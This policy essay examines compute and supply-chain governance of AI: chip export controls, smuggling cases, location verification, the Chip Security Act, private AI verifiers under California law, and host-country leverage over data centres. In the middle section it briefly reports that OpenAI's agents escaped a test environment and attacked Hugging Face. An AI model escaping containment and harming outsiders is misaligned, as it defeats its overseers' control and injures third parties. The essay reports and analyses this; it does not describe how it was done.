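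Punishing a supplier that refuses is a much greater power. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that, if the Washington ruling stands, officials could use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with what an agency wants. The designation would still be narrower than Hegseth's original ban. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), contractors may have to stop using Claude for government contract work, but whether they can use it for general administration will depend on the case.

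Even with that threat, the government did not get Anthropic to drop its two limits. Adevărul reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, less than two months after losing in Washington. Officials also could not easily do without its technology. In April they were discussing its new Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency was already starting to use it, according to news reports cited by the California court.

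Governments can use their buying power to loosen AI safeguards as well as to strengthen them. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A later administration could order an audit clause in the same way. A contract worth $100 million a year would give a large developer little reason to accept duties covering its whole business. But if every federal agency made the same demand of every supplier, a company that agreed would at least not lose federal sales to a less careful rival.

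## The case against using the supply chain for oversight

The Pentagon used its power over Anthropic to demand fewer safeguards, which is not the kind of oversight most supporters want. Critics of supply-chain oversight have broader objections. Some think hardware is the wrong place to regulate AI at home. Chip companies and their allies think export controls give up American influence abroad. Others ask why a few governments and companies should hold powers that affect everyone else.

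### Monitoring inside the chip

The policy researcher Dean Ball thinks that governing AI through compute is unsuitable for domestic oversight, though he accepts much of the case for it in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He agrees that frontier AI needs frontier chips and that officials can track a physical product more easily than software. He also judged in April 2025 that the export controls on China had worked reasonably well.

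Export controls are meant to deny chips to someone, and Ball thinks it makes no sense for a government to deny them to its own economy. The remaining option is monitoring, for which manufacturers could build a small extra processor into each AI chip to report the chip's location and security. In principle, the processor could also examine the chip's calculations for signs of misuse. Ball sees one advantage in this, which is that the hardware could monitor how people use models with published weights, something the developers of those models cannot do.

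Ball thinks monitoring chips for misuse would do too much harm. A chip handles text as numbers, so a monitor would have to work out what the customer had written. Ball argues that the government would at least be requiring a security flaw in every frontier AI chip, and at worst would gain a back door for surveillance of all the computing done on those chips. He cites the American law that requires phone companies to make wiretapping possible for the police. Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks at least partly through those wiretap systems. Ball also expects chip monitoring to drive some users underground, since people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers.

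He also warns that hardware controls tend to grow. The Biden administration began in 2022 by restricting exports of a narrow range of products to China. Buyers found ways round the rules, and within about two years officials had written the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered large data centres almost everywhere. The November 2026 rule on remote access supports his point. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the Diffusion Rule but also claimed authority over who rents second-hand chips in Norway.

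Ball's argument is convincing against chips that monitor their users' work, but much weaker against measures that only count chips or the hours they run. A cloud provider can report the number of chips on a customer's bill without reading the customer's files. The quarterly reports on large clusters that the Bureau proposed in 2024 would have required no change to any chip. A check on a chip's location does not have to monitor its calculations either, though any extra component gives hackers something to attack.

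Denying compute at home can also make sense when it targets a single developer. If a developer broke a safety law, officials could order its cloud provider to suspend service. This would not limit the domestic economy, just as grounding one airline does not end air travel. Ball himself supports offering data centre operators easier federal permits on the condition that they meet strict cybersecurity standards.

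### Private verifiers in place of a regulator

Ball does not want a central AI regulator either. He expects doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies to lobby such an agency for rules that protect their jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's answers. He also doubts that Congress would fund it. He points out that both parties support export controls, yet the Bureau enforces them with old computer systems and too little money.

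He would leave most of the work to private organisations, in a scheme that runs as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. Each body writes its own standards for safety and security.
3. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year.
4. While certified, the developer is protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
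5. The private body can withdraw the certificate, and the commission can withdraw the private body's licence.

Developers would join for the legal protection. Under American tort law, which covers wrongful injury, victims of a fraud might sue the company whose model the fraudster used. Ball thinks this is a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. Fraud victims can't sue the phone company over a swindler's calls, and he would treat AI developers the same way. He also objects that judges and juries with no special knowledge would end up writing the first real safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

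The protection would not apply to a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or to harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes from its test environment and injures outsiders. OpenAI's agents did much the same to Hugging Face 15 months after he wrote, so OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit under his scheme.

Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient verifier. Ball answers that if the commission revokes a verifier's licence, all of its customers lose their protection at once. A careful company therefore has reason to avoid a lax verifier, because another customer's accident could end its own protection. The threat may be hard to carry out against a popular verifier, however. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used the same one, revoking its licence would expose most of the American frontier industry to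 lawsuits in a single day, and officials would hesitate.

### What California enacted

A California bill proposed part of this idea. The first version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harm from models certified by private organisations that the state's attorney general had designated, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill.

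Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker SB 813, without the shield, on 9 September 2026, together with a companion law, AB 1405. The final text, reproduced by the legislative tracker GovBuddy in *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, its having passed such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

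AB 1405 regulates the wider group of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling or carrying out an audit covered by the law must first register with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit or have a financial interest that would impair its independence. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

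A House draft of June 2026, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, used similar private verifiers but made them compulsory for large developers.

| | Ball's proposal | California's two laws | House draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves verifiers | A new commission | Government Operations Agency | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Must developers use one? | No | No | Large developers must, twice a year |
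| Legal effect of an audit | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | Evidence that a court may consider | Check on compliance with the act |
| What happens to a bad verifier | It loses its licence and its customers lose their protection | It can lose its designation or registration | It can lose its licence |

California has adopted Ball's approved verifiers without the incentive that was supposed to bring them customers. Illinois may supply some customers, since its compulsory audits begin in January 2028, the same month as California's deadline. An auditor approved by California would have an advantage in bidding for those audits.

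The final law also lacks the seven-member standards commission that earlier drafts included. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for medicine, transport, finance and everything else. The agency must instead convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Neither version solves the practical problems of finding private verifiers and paying for good work. Technology trade groups called the present AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the site of Senator Jerry McNerney's office.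 At that price, 25 investigations would use up the 2026 budget of the federal office that evaluates models. METR also did the analysis with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

California allows verifiers to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Accountants work on the same terms, but they have many clients and can survive losing one. A verifier that specializes in frontier AI may have only five, so it depends more on each. Anthropic has suggested public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would address that dependence better than a rule about fees.

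Private governance can work alongside compute governance, though Ball presents it as an alternative. A verifier that suspected a developer of hiding a training run could ask for the developer's cloud invoices. Without records from another company in the supply chain, the verifier would depend on what the developer chose to show it.

### Market share as influence

Chip companies make a different complaint. Jensen Huang argues that export controls help Huawei, and that the United States gains power over countries that use its chips. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) recounts how he lobbied President Trump to allow sales of the H20 by arguing that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none.

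The influence builds up slowly. Engineers at a company that buys Nvidia chips write their software in CUDA, and the company then hires people who know it. Switching becomes more expensive each year because there is more code to rewrite and more staff to retrain. The seller's revenue pays for the next generation of chips, which keeps customers from looking elsewhere. The seller's government can then threaten to stop the supply. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

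Few people who make this argument want to abolish controls. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, accepts restrictions on the most advanced chips but wants the rest of the world to build on American technology. The dispute over the chip bills in Congress has revived the argument. In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) urged lawmakers to pass a defence bill that would not harm the AI chip industry.

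The argument is strongest for countries other than China. In November 2026 the Bureau extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries, so a local data-centre company there needs the Bureau's approval to get them. Huawei can offer such a company its own chips without that approval. Advocates of oversight have as much reason as Nvidia to worry about losing these customers. The Bureau can regulate a data centre in Norway only because the chips inside depend on American technology, so any customer that stops using that technology is no longer subject to the Bureau's authority.

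Security experts and former Trump officials wrote a letter calling the H20 decision a "strategic misstep" and a danger to America's military and economic lead. The chips would also add to China's computing power immediately, regardless of their later effect on American influence.

A government that recognises an attempt to make it dependent on a product can also refuse to buy it, at least if it has some alternative. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Dependence also gives a seller useful influence only if the seller is willing to cut customers off, which is itself an export control. Customers who expect to be cut off will look for a second supplier in advance.

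Phenomenal World is critical of the chip industry but considers the export controls a failure. It argues that DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 roughly matched leading American models, either managed without American chips, in which case the controls missed their target, or obtained them illegally, in which case officials had failed to enforce the rules. But DeepSeek may have used American chips legally. It reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on H800s, which the 2022 rule had let Nvidia sell to China. This suggests that the rule was badly drawn, but it is little evidence of whether a better one would have worked.

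A more basic limitation of market share for public oversight is that Nvidia learns who its customers are, but officials do not learn what those customers are training. Officials get that information by attaching reporting conditions to licences, so they would not get it if chips were sold freely, however popular the chips were.

### Whose oversight?

Dependence on American chips looks less attractive to the countries that depend on them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares their position with that of oil-producing countries in the twentieth-century Middle East, where concession agreements gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights over land, and thus a degree of control that normally belongs to a state. Technology companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres, and Yew and colleagues warn that these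 companies may end up deciding what sovereignty means.

The paper distinguishes four meanings of the word, which helps in judging what a customer gets. The last column below applies them to a national cloud built with Nvidia chips.

| Kind of sovereignty | What it means | Does the national cloud provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Control over what crosses the border | Largely, for data kept at home |
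| Domestic | Effective authority inside the country | Partly, since local officials can inspect the building |
| Westphalian | No outside power has authority there | No, because American export rules still apply to the chips |
| International legal | Recognition by other states | Perhaps, as a partner in AI agreements |

The Norwegian data centre that needs the US government's permission to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company is an example of the third row. Norwegian voters cannot remove the US officials who make that decision.

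American officials have also used these powers for purposes other than safety. The H200 policy protects American buyers from shortages and brings the Treasury a quarter of the revenue. Under the Diffusion Rule, Washington would have set computing allowances for most of the world's countries, which had no vote on them. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 offered American hardware and services to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". Phenomenal World objects that these countries would get leased access to AI platforms rather than the knowledge to build their own.

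Defenders of American control can reply that nobody else is ready to provide oversight. Ball sees no current path to a global AI authority because of the rivalry between the United States and China, and thinks private verifiers could work across borders more easily than governments can. People in Kenya would also benefit if an American agency stopped a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. And the United States does not control the whole supply chain, because it depends on the Netherlands for lithography, Taiwan for manufacturing and South Korea for memory.

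The reply works as long as the controlling government wants what other publics want. The November rule is a poor example of such agreement because it screens cloud customers by nationality and does not address the safety of their models. Allied consent would also be a weak safeguard if the MATCH Act passes in a form close to its April version, because the US government could then impose controls without that consent. Most countries are not consulted at all, since they have neither a chip industry nor a large cloud company.

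### What other countries can withhold

A country without a chip or cloud industry still has things that AI companies want, such as customers. The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese developers because they sell in Europe. South Korea's data protection authority investigated DeepSeek for sending users' data abroad. A country of five million people can pass the same law, but a developer may leave its market.

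Data centres need land and electricity, so a host government can demand information in return, as Malaysia has done on chip imports and power use. Its bargaining position should improve after construction, because the company cannot take the building away. Oil-producing countries relied on this when they nationalised foreign companies' wells. But AI chips lose value much faster than an oil field does, so a government that seized a data centre would own ageing hardware within a few years and need the same suppliers to replace it. The underlying difference, according to Yew and colleagues, is that oil companies came to buy a resource the host already had, while AI companies present themselves as bringing one.

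Minerals give some countries more power. In October 2025 China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which American technology and defence companies need. Few other countries could do the same. Nvidia's tantalum, tin and gold come from hundreds of companies, so if one mining country stopped exporting them, it might do little more than raise the price.

Governments can also use models with published weights, which no foreign supplier can switch off. Singapore's SEA-LION models handle Indonesian languages better than leading commercial models do, according to Yew and colleagues. Using such models protects a country's public services and languages, but it gives the country no say over how OpenAI tests its next model.

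Small countries could gain more by acting together. The *AI Playbook for Small States*, which Singapore and Rwanda wrote for a group of 108 countries, recommends that they pool their demand and talent. If all 108 refused to buy from any developer that would not report accidents to them, the developer would have more to lose than in a dispute with one country. But they would have less leverage than the oil producers who coordinated their policies in 1973, whose customers could not quickly find other oil. Small states would be withholding only their purchases, and would have to do without the best models while they waited.

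## Can governments tell where chips go after sale?

Supporters of chip control assume that officials can track chips well enough to catch most buyers who secretly pass them on. If officials can't, the controls raise the price of chips in China without keeping many out, and only buyers who would have behaved well anyway follow the licence conditions. The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on the same assumption, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can limit what a data centre rents to Chinese companies only if it knows that the data centre has the chips.

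Few people now dispute that some controlled chips have reached China. People disagree about how many, and whether better checks would make much difference.

### Estimates of the trade

The most quoted estimate is that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. Grunewald and Fist had to infer the number from indirect evidence, and 140,000 is the median of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Campaigners tend to cite only the median. For example, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports compulsory location checks, does this and values the chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, or about $36,000 to $50,000 each.

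How much smuggling added to China's computing power depends heavily on where in that range the true number lies. Nvidia legally sold an estimated one million H20s to China in the same year, with a combined TPP of about 2.4 billion. If 140,000 chips were smuggled and all were H100s, their combined TPP was about 2.2 billion, which would have nearly doubled the processing power that China got from Nvidia that year. With 10,000 smuggled H100s, the increase would have been about 7 per cent.

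A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At the same value per chip, that is 20,000 to 28,000 chips, or 80,000 to 112,000 a year if that rate held. The Atlantic Council, another supporter of location checks, claims that half of the AI chips shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 went on to China, but one month's figure for one country is a weak basis for an annual total.

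According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. But the detected diversion must be smaller than the total, and nobody knows by how much.

Criminal cases give firmer numbers for a smaller part of the trade. By December 2025 American prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to send more than $160 million of Nvidia chips to China, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. That is about 3 per cent of campaigners' estimate of the 2024 trade's value. Either the authorities catch very little or the estimate is too high, and court cases alone can't show which. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly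 over chips that went to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The most prominent American case began in 2026, when prosecutors indicted three men connected with Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. One was an executive and another a senior employee. Prosecutors allege that the men conspired to smuggle chips to China, in part by deceiving inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that, after the indictment, Senators Banks and Warren urged the Commerce Department to suspend licences for Nvidia's chips bound for China and for intermediaries in South-East Asia. Nvidia said it did not know about the scheme.

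### Megaspeed and Nvidia's own checks

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating it in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

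The case became a national scandal in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of his affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, an accusation China calls groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, the same day the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them goods under American export control now needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

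Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the government restricted the company. In November 2025, between those two events, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators asked him about that interview at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026. He replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. He also said he had learned only later about the "no sell" decision, which Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had made.

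The dates show how little Huang's public assurances revealed about what Nvidia was doing, but they don't prove that he lied, because a company can drop a customer as a precaution without thinking it guilty. At the hearing he changed his general position. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said, as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He blamed companies several sales down the chain and maintained that Megaspeed was not among them. Senator Warren said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up at a data-centre project in Shanghai, according to Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. The criminal investigation was still open.

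Representative Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, said that in House interviews that week Huang had named Teter as the person in charge of export controls, and Teter had said it wasn't really him. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). These are politicians' summaries of private interviews. Nvidia had already started to strengthen its controls in November, when it formed a board committee on exports and announced a new post of chief compliance officer. The senators also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear on 17 December.

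### What inspectors can do

The Bureau has few people to look for missing chips. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia, according to the Atlantic Council, and it had historically checked how buyers used less than 1 per cent of exported goods. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the Bureau in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, expect that the Bureau would still be short of resources with this funding.

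Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight agent must file the details electronically, and the Bureau and the customs service can read them. These filings record what a buyer has received over the years, but an inspector needs to know what should be in the building today. Most buyers don't have to keep such an inventory, but foreign data centres that the Bureau has approved in advance must keep one and report twice a year.

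The law also limits what Nvidia must find out. Much of its output goes to server makers and distributors, who sell to a scattered network of small resellers. Once a chip has been resold, Nvidia is liable for its diversion only if the company had "knowledge" of the plan, although it may not ignore warning signs or avoid learning about them. Huang's written statement, quoted by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), closely followed that test, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but the Bureau usually needs their governments' help to inspect their records.

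An inspector who does get into a data centre can compare the serial numbers on the chips with the export records. A random sample is enough to find a large theft. If a tenth of the chips are missing, a check of 30 serial numbers has a

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 per cent

chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for a similar chance. The inspector must choose the sample and confirm that the chips work, because a label proves little.

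Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to check a sample of chips without sending an inspector. The Bureau would choose chips at random and give their owner a day or two to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips (about nine a year for every 2,000, in one study of 1,056 Nvidia processors), so a few requests would not disrupt them much. The Bureau would first need a register of who owns each chip, which it lacks, and the embassies and consulates would need secure storage and trained staff.

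Inspectors also visit only the sites they know about, and sampling can't fix this. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme. Export officials can miss an undisclosed warehouse of chips in the same way.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification would let officials check many chips without visiting them. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back:

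1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the measured time includes both directions. The chip can therefore be no further away than

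200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server that contacted it. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run straight and the equipment takes time to respond. The chip doesn't report its position, so the method doesn't depend on satellite signals, which are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

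Timing a chip's replies to a server works better the farther the server is from the country to be ruled out. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds comfortably rules out mainland China. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China on its own only if the chip replied within 1.3 milliseconds, and ordinary network delays could use up most of that time. Servers in several places can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats such network measurements as one check among several, and recommends extra checks for chips close to the border of a country under export controls.

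A quick reply rules out distant locations, but a slow one proves almost nothing, because the chip may be in China or the network may be busy. A missing reply doesn't prove smuggling either, since chips break and owners switch them off. Officials would have to treat late or missing replies as reasons to ask questions, and there could be too many to follow up. If the system checked a million chips a day and raised a false alarm for one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Bureau to need the equivalent of ten more employees under the bill, and they would have other work too. The system would therefore have to repeat failed checks automatically and refer only the chips that kept failing for days to officials.

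The method also can't track a chip until it is installed and connected to a network. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer, investigations have found that chips are typically diverted in transit. If officials had a register to compare with the replies, they could still notice that a chip sold to a Malaysian data centre in March had not replied by June. Avellar and Grunewald accept that a capable smuggler might defeat the timing check itself, and would combine it with visits and video inspections. They argue that the check is worth having if it makes smuggling more expensive.

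Even a perfect location check can't show who uses a chip or why. A rack in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet. To find out who is renting it and why, officials need the cloud provider's customer records.

### Trials and Nvidia's software

Researchers have demonstrated a basic version of the timing check on H100s, using ordinary servers from Google's cloud. Avellar and Grunewald think a full system would take about a year to introduce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a slightly older study, also rated the idea highly feasible, but estimated that it would take two to four years and called its precision relatively low. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).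 Alphabet has an easier task than the Bureau would, because it is checking chips in its own data centres.

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, voluntary software that it presented mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the condition of their chips. The software also estimates the location of chips, starting with the Blackwell generation, from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

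On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that some overseas AI cloud companies would have to use the tracking software so that the Commerce Department could audit their chips. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. xAI's Colossus cluster had about that many chips when it opened in 2024, so most of Nvidia's chips are still outside the system. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia has not said what will happen to a customer that refuses. Nvidia would also be collecting the evidence on its own customers, which is awkward after Megaspeed.

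### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. The version introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export (US Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025)). Licence holders would also have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security if they obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere it wasn't authorised to be.

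Later drafts allowed more ways to comply. A July 2025 text published by the House Rules Committee accepts regular on-site audits and timed signals. It also accepts a certificate from an American company that all its chips are accounted for, if the company keeps continuous and secure control of them. Such a certificate is reasonable for a data centre in Malaysia that Microsoft owns and runs, but it would be much weaker if officials extended it to chips that an American company had sold to someone else. A June 2026 amendment added a government study of which methods could reliably show that someone had diverted a chip or gained illegal access to it, and at what cost.

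The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and the annual defence bill is now due to include it. Eastland reports that the final version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Bureau would therefore choose the method, and if it were cautious, it could settle for paperwork rather than location tracking.

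The Act would not give anyone the power to switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored it, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to confirm they have a valid licence before they can connect.

### Cost, security and trust

In July 2025, technology trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked Congress to study their feasibility first. The published cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald put the software at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, assuming 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million equals the value of only 250 to 350 smuggled chips at the campaigners' prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimates a further $12 million of government spending up to 2031. None of these figures includes the time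 data centres would spend explaining false alarms, which nobody has enough experience to estimate.

The industry's claim that tracking may not work is now much less convincing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and possibly infeasible. Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that of course they could do it, but never put this in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but by the end of November it was imposing its own version on customers. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Teter had helped direct the association's lobbying against tighter export controls, so the association's doubts were not independent of Nvidia's commercial interests.

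A better objection concerns security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give hackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993 while keeping copies of the keys. A researcher soon found a flaw in the chip, and few people bought it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill says it does not require a "kill switch" or a device that stops a chip from working in certain places.

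That reply addresses the worst fears but not the more ordinary risk of a software bug. Any software that answers messages from outside can contain one, and a bug repeated on millions of chips would be valuable to an attacker. Clipper is still a poor comparison, because the landmark server holds no key to the customer's data and receives only information about which chip answered and when. Data centres that stay off the internet for security could use on-site audits instead, if the Bureau allows it.

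Foreign buyers may not care about these distinctions. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as back doors, which Nvidia denies. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the trade group ITI expects Chinese companies to advertise their chips as "tracking-free". ITI is particularly worried that one version of the bill mentions checking what chips are used for. Such checks would revive the objection to surveillance inside the chip, which Congress could answer by limiting the required checks to location.

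The Atlantic Council thinks that tracking would help sales, because officials could approve more exports if they could see where the chips were. This is plausible for Malaysia or Thailand, where a buyer now has to wait for a licence and might accept a location check for a faster answer. Buyers have few alternatives while Huawei is short of memory, but they may have more by 2030, and those who resent the checks could then switch suppliers. Nvidia's new requirement will give some early evidence of how buyers respond, since the affected cloud companies must either install the software or find another supplier.

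### A trial that could settle the question

Nobody has published a test of location checks on a large fleet of chips already in use. The 100,000 chips under Fleet Intelligence would be enough for one, if Nvidia let an independent team choose the sample and publish the results. The team would compare the software's readings with a physical count and report how many chips responded, how many the software placed in the right country, and how often it raised a false alarm. Results from northern Vietnam, which borders China, would be more informative than results from Singapore.

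The team should also move some chips without telling the people who run the software. If it moved 300 chips across a border and the software detected every one, the true miss rate would probably be below 1 per cent. These trials would not test the system against a skilled smuggler, so security specialists would have to attack it separately and could give the details to the Bureau in private.

A second test needs no new technology. Nvidia and the server makers know the serial numbers of the chips they have sold abroad. The Bureau could compare these records with the chips that data centres can show they have, by signal or by inspection, to get a list of missing chips and their last known corporate owners. Some of the missing chips would turn out to be broken or in storage, and the rest would provide the first count of diverted chips that is not based on a guess.

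## Does AI development move when one jurisdiction acts?

A government may be able to track every chip on its territory, but the owner could install the next ones abroad. Opponents of compute taxes and safety rules often warn of this. How seriously to take the warning depends on what would have to move. A data centre can't move, but its chips can within weeks and a training run can within hours. A developer can also stay where it is and stop selling in a country whose rules it dislikes.

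### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon described the underlying problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which dealt with multinational companies and the countries that hosted their mines, oil fields and factories. He called it the "obsolescing bargain". Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out how it works:

1. Before it invests, a company can choose among several countries, so each offers it good terms.
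2. Once it has built something it can't take away, the host can hold that investment hostage.
3. The host becomes less satisfied with the deal, especially if profits turn out higher than expected and flow abroad. Local companies may also have learned to do the work.
4. The government demands more, from higher taxes to outright seizure.

The theory fits the nationalisations of the early 1970s well, but Eden and colleagues report much weaker support for it in manufacturing. High-technology companies in particular kept their bargaining power because they could offer a stream of new technology that the host country could not easily copy. The Mexican government's bargaining position was strongest when foreign carmakers first wanted to enter its market, and weakened later as local suppliers came to depend on the carmakers.

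A data centre's building and grid connection are fixed, but operators usually replace their equipment every three to five years, according to *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, a 2019 study by JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditors. The owner therefore has to decide repeatedly where to invest. As an invented example, suppose a site costs $3 billion for the building and power supply and $7 billion for chips. If the host government doubles its taxes in the second year, the owner has a lot to lose by leaving. By the fifth year the old chips are worth little, and the owner needs another $7 billion of new ones, which it can install in another country. The host's leverage is then limited to the $3 billion building and power supply, unless electricity is too scarce elsewhere for the owner to move.

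Computing workloads are even easier to move. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 800 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits a second can send abroad in about a minute. The 15 trillion tokens of training data, at four bytes each, would take 80 minutes. A developer could therefore resume a training run in another country the same day if an equally large cluster were free there. That is realistic for a run on a few hundred chips but usually not for one on 100,000, because developers reserve clusters of that size long in advance.

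The host can also lose when an operator leaves. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) warns that utilities may build power plants and lines for data centres that later close, leaving other customers to pay for that infrastructure. A large operator's threat to leave can therefore worry a state even when leaving would be expensive for the operator too.

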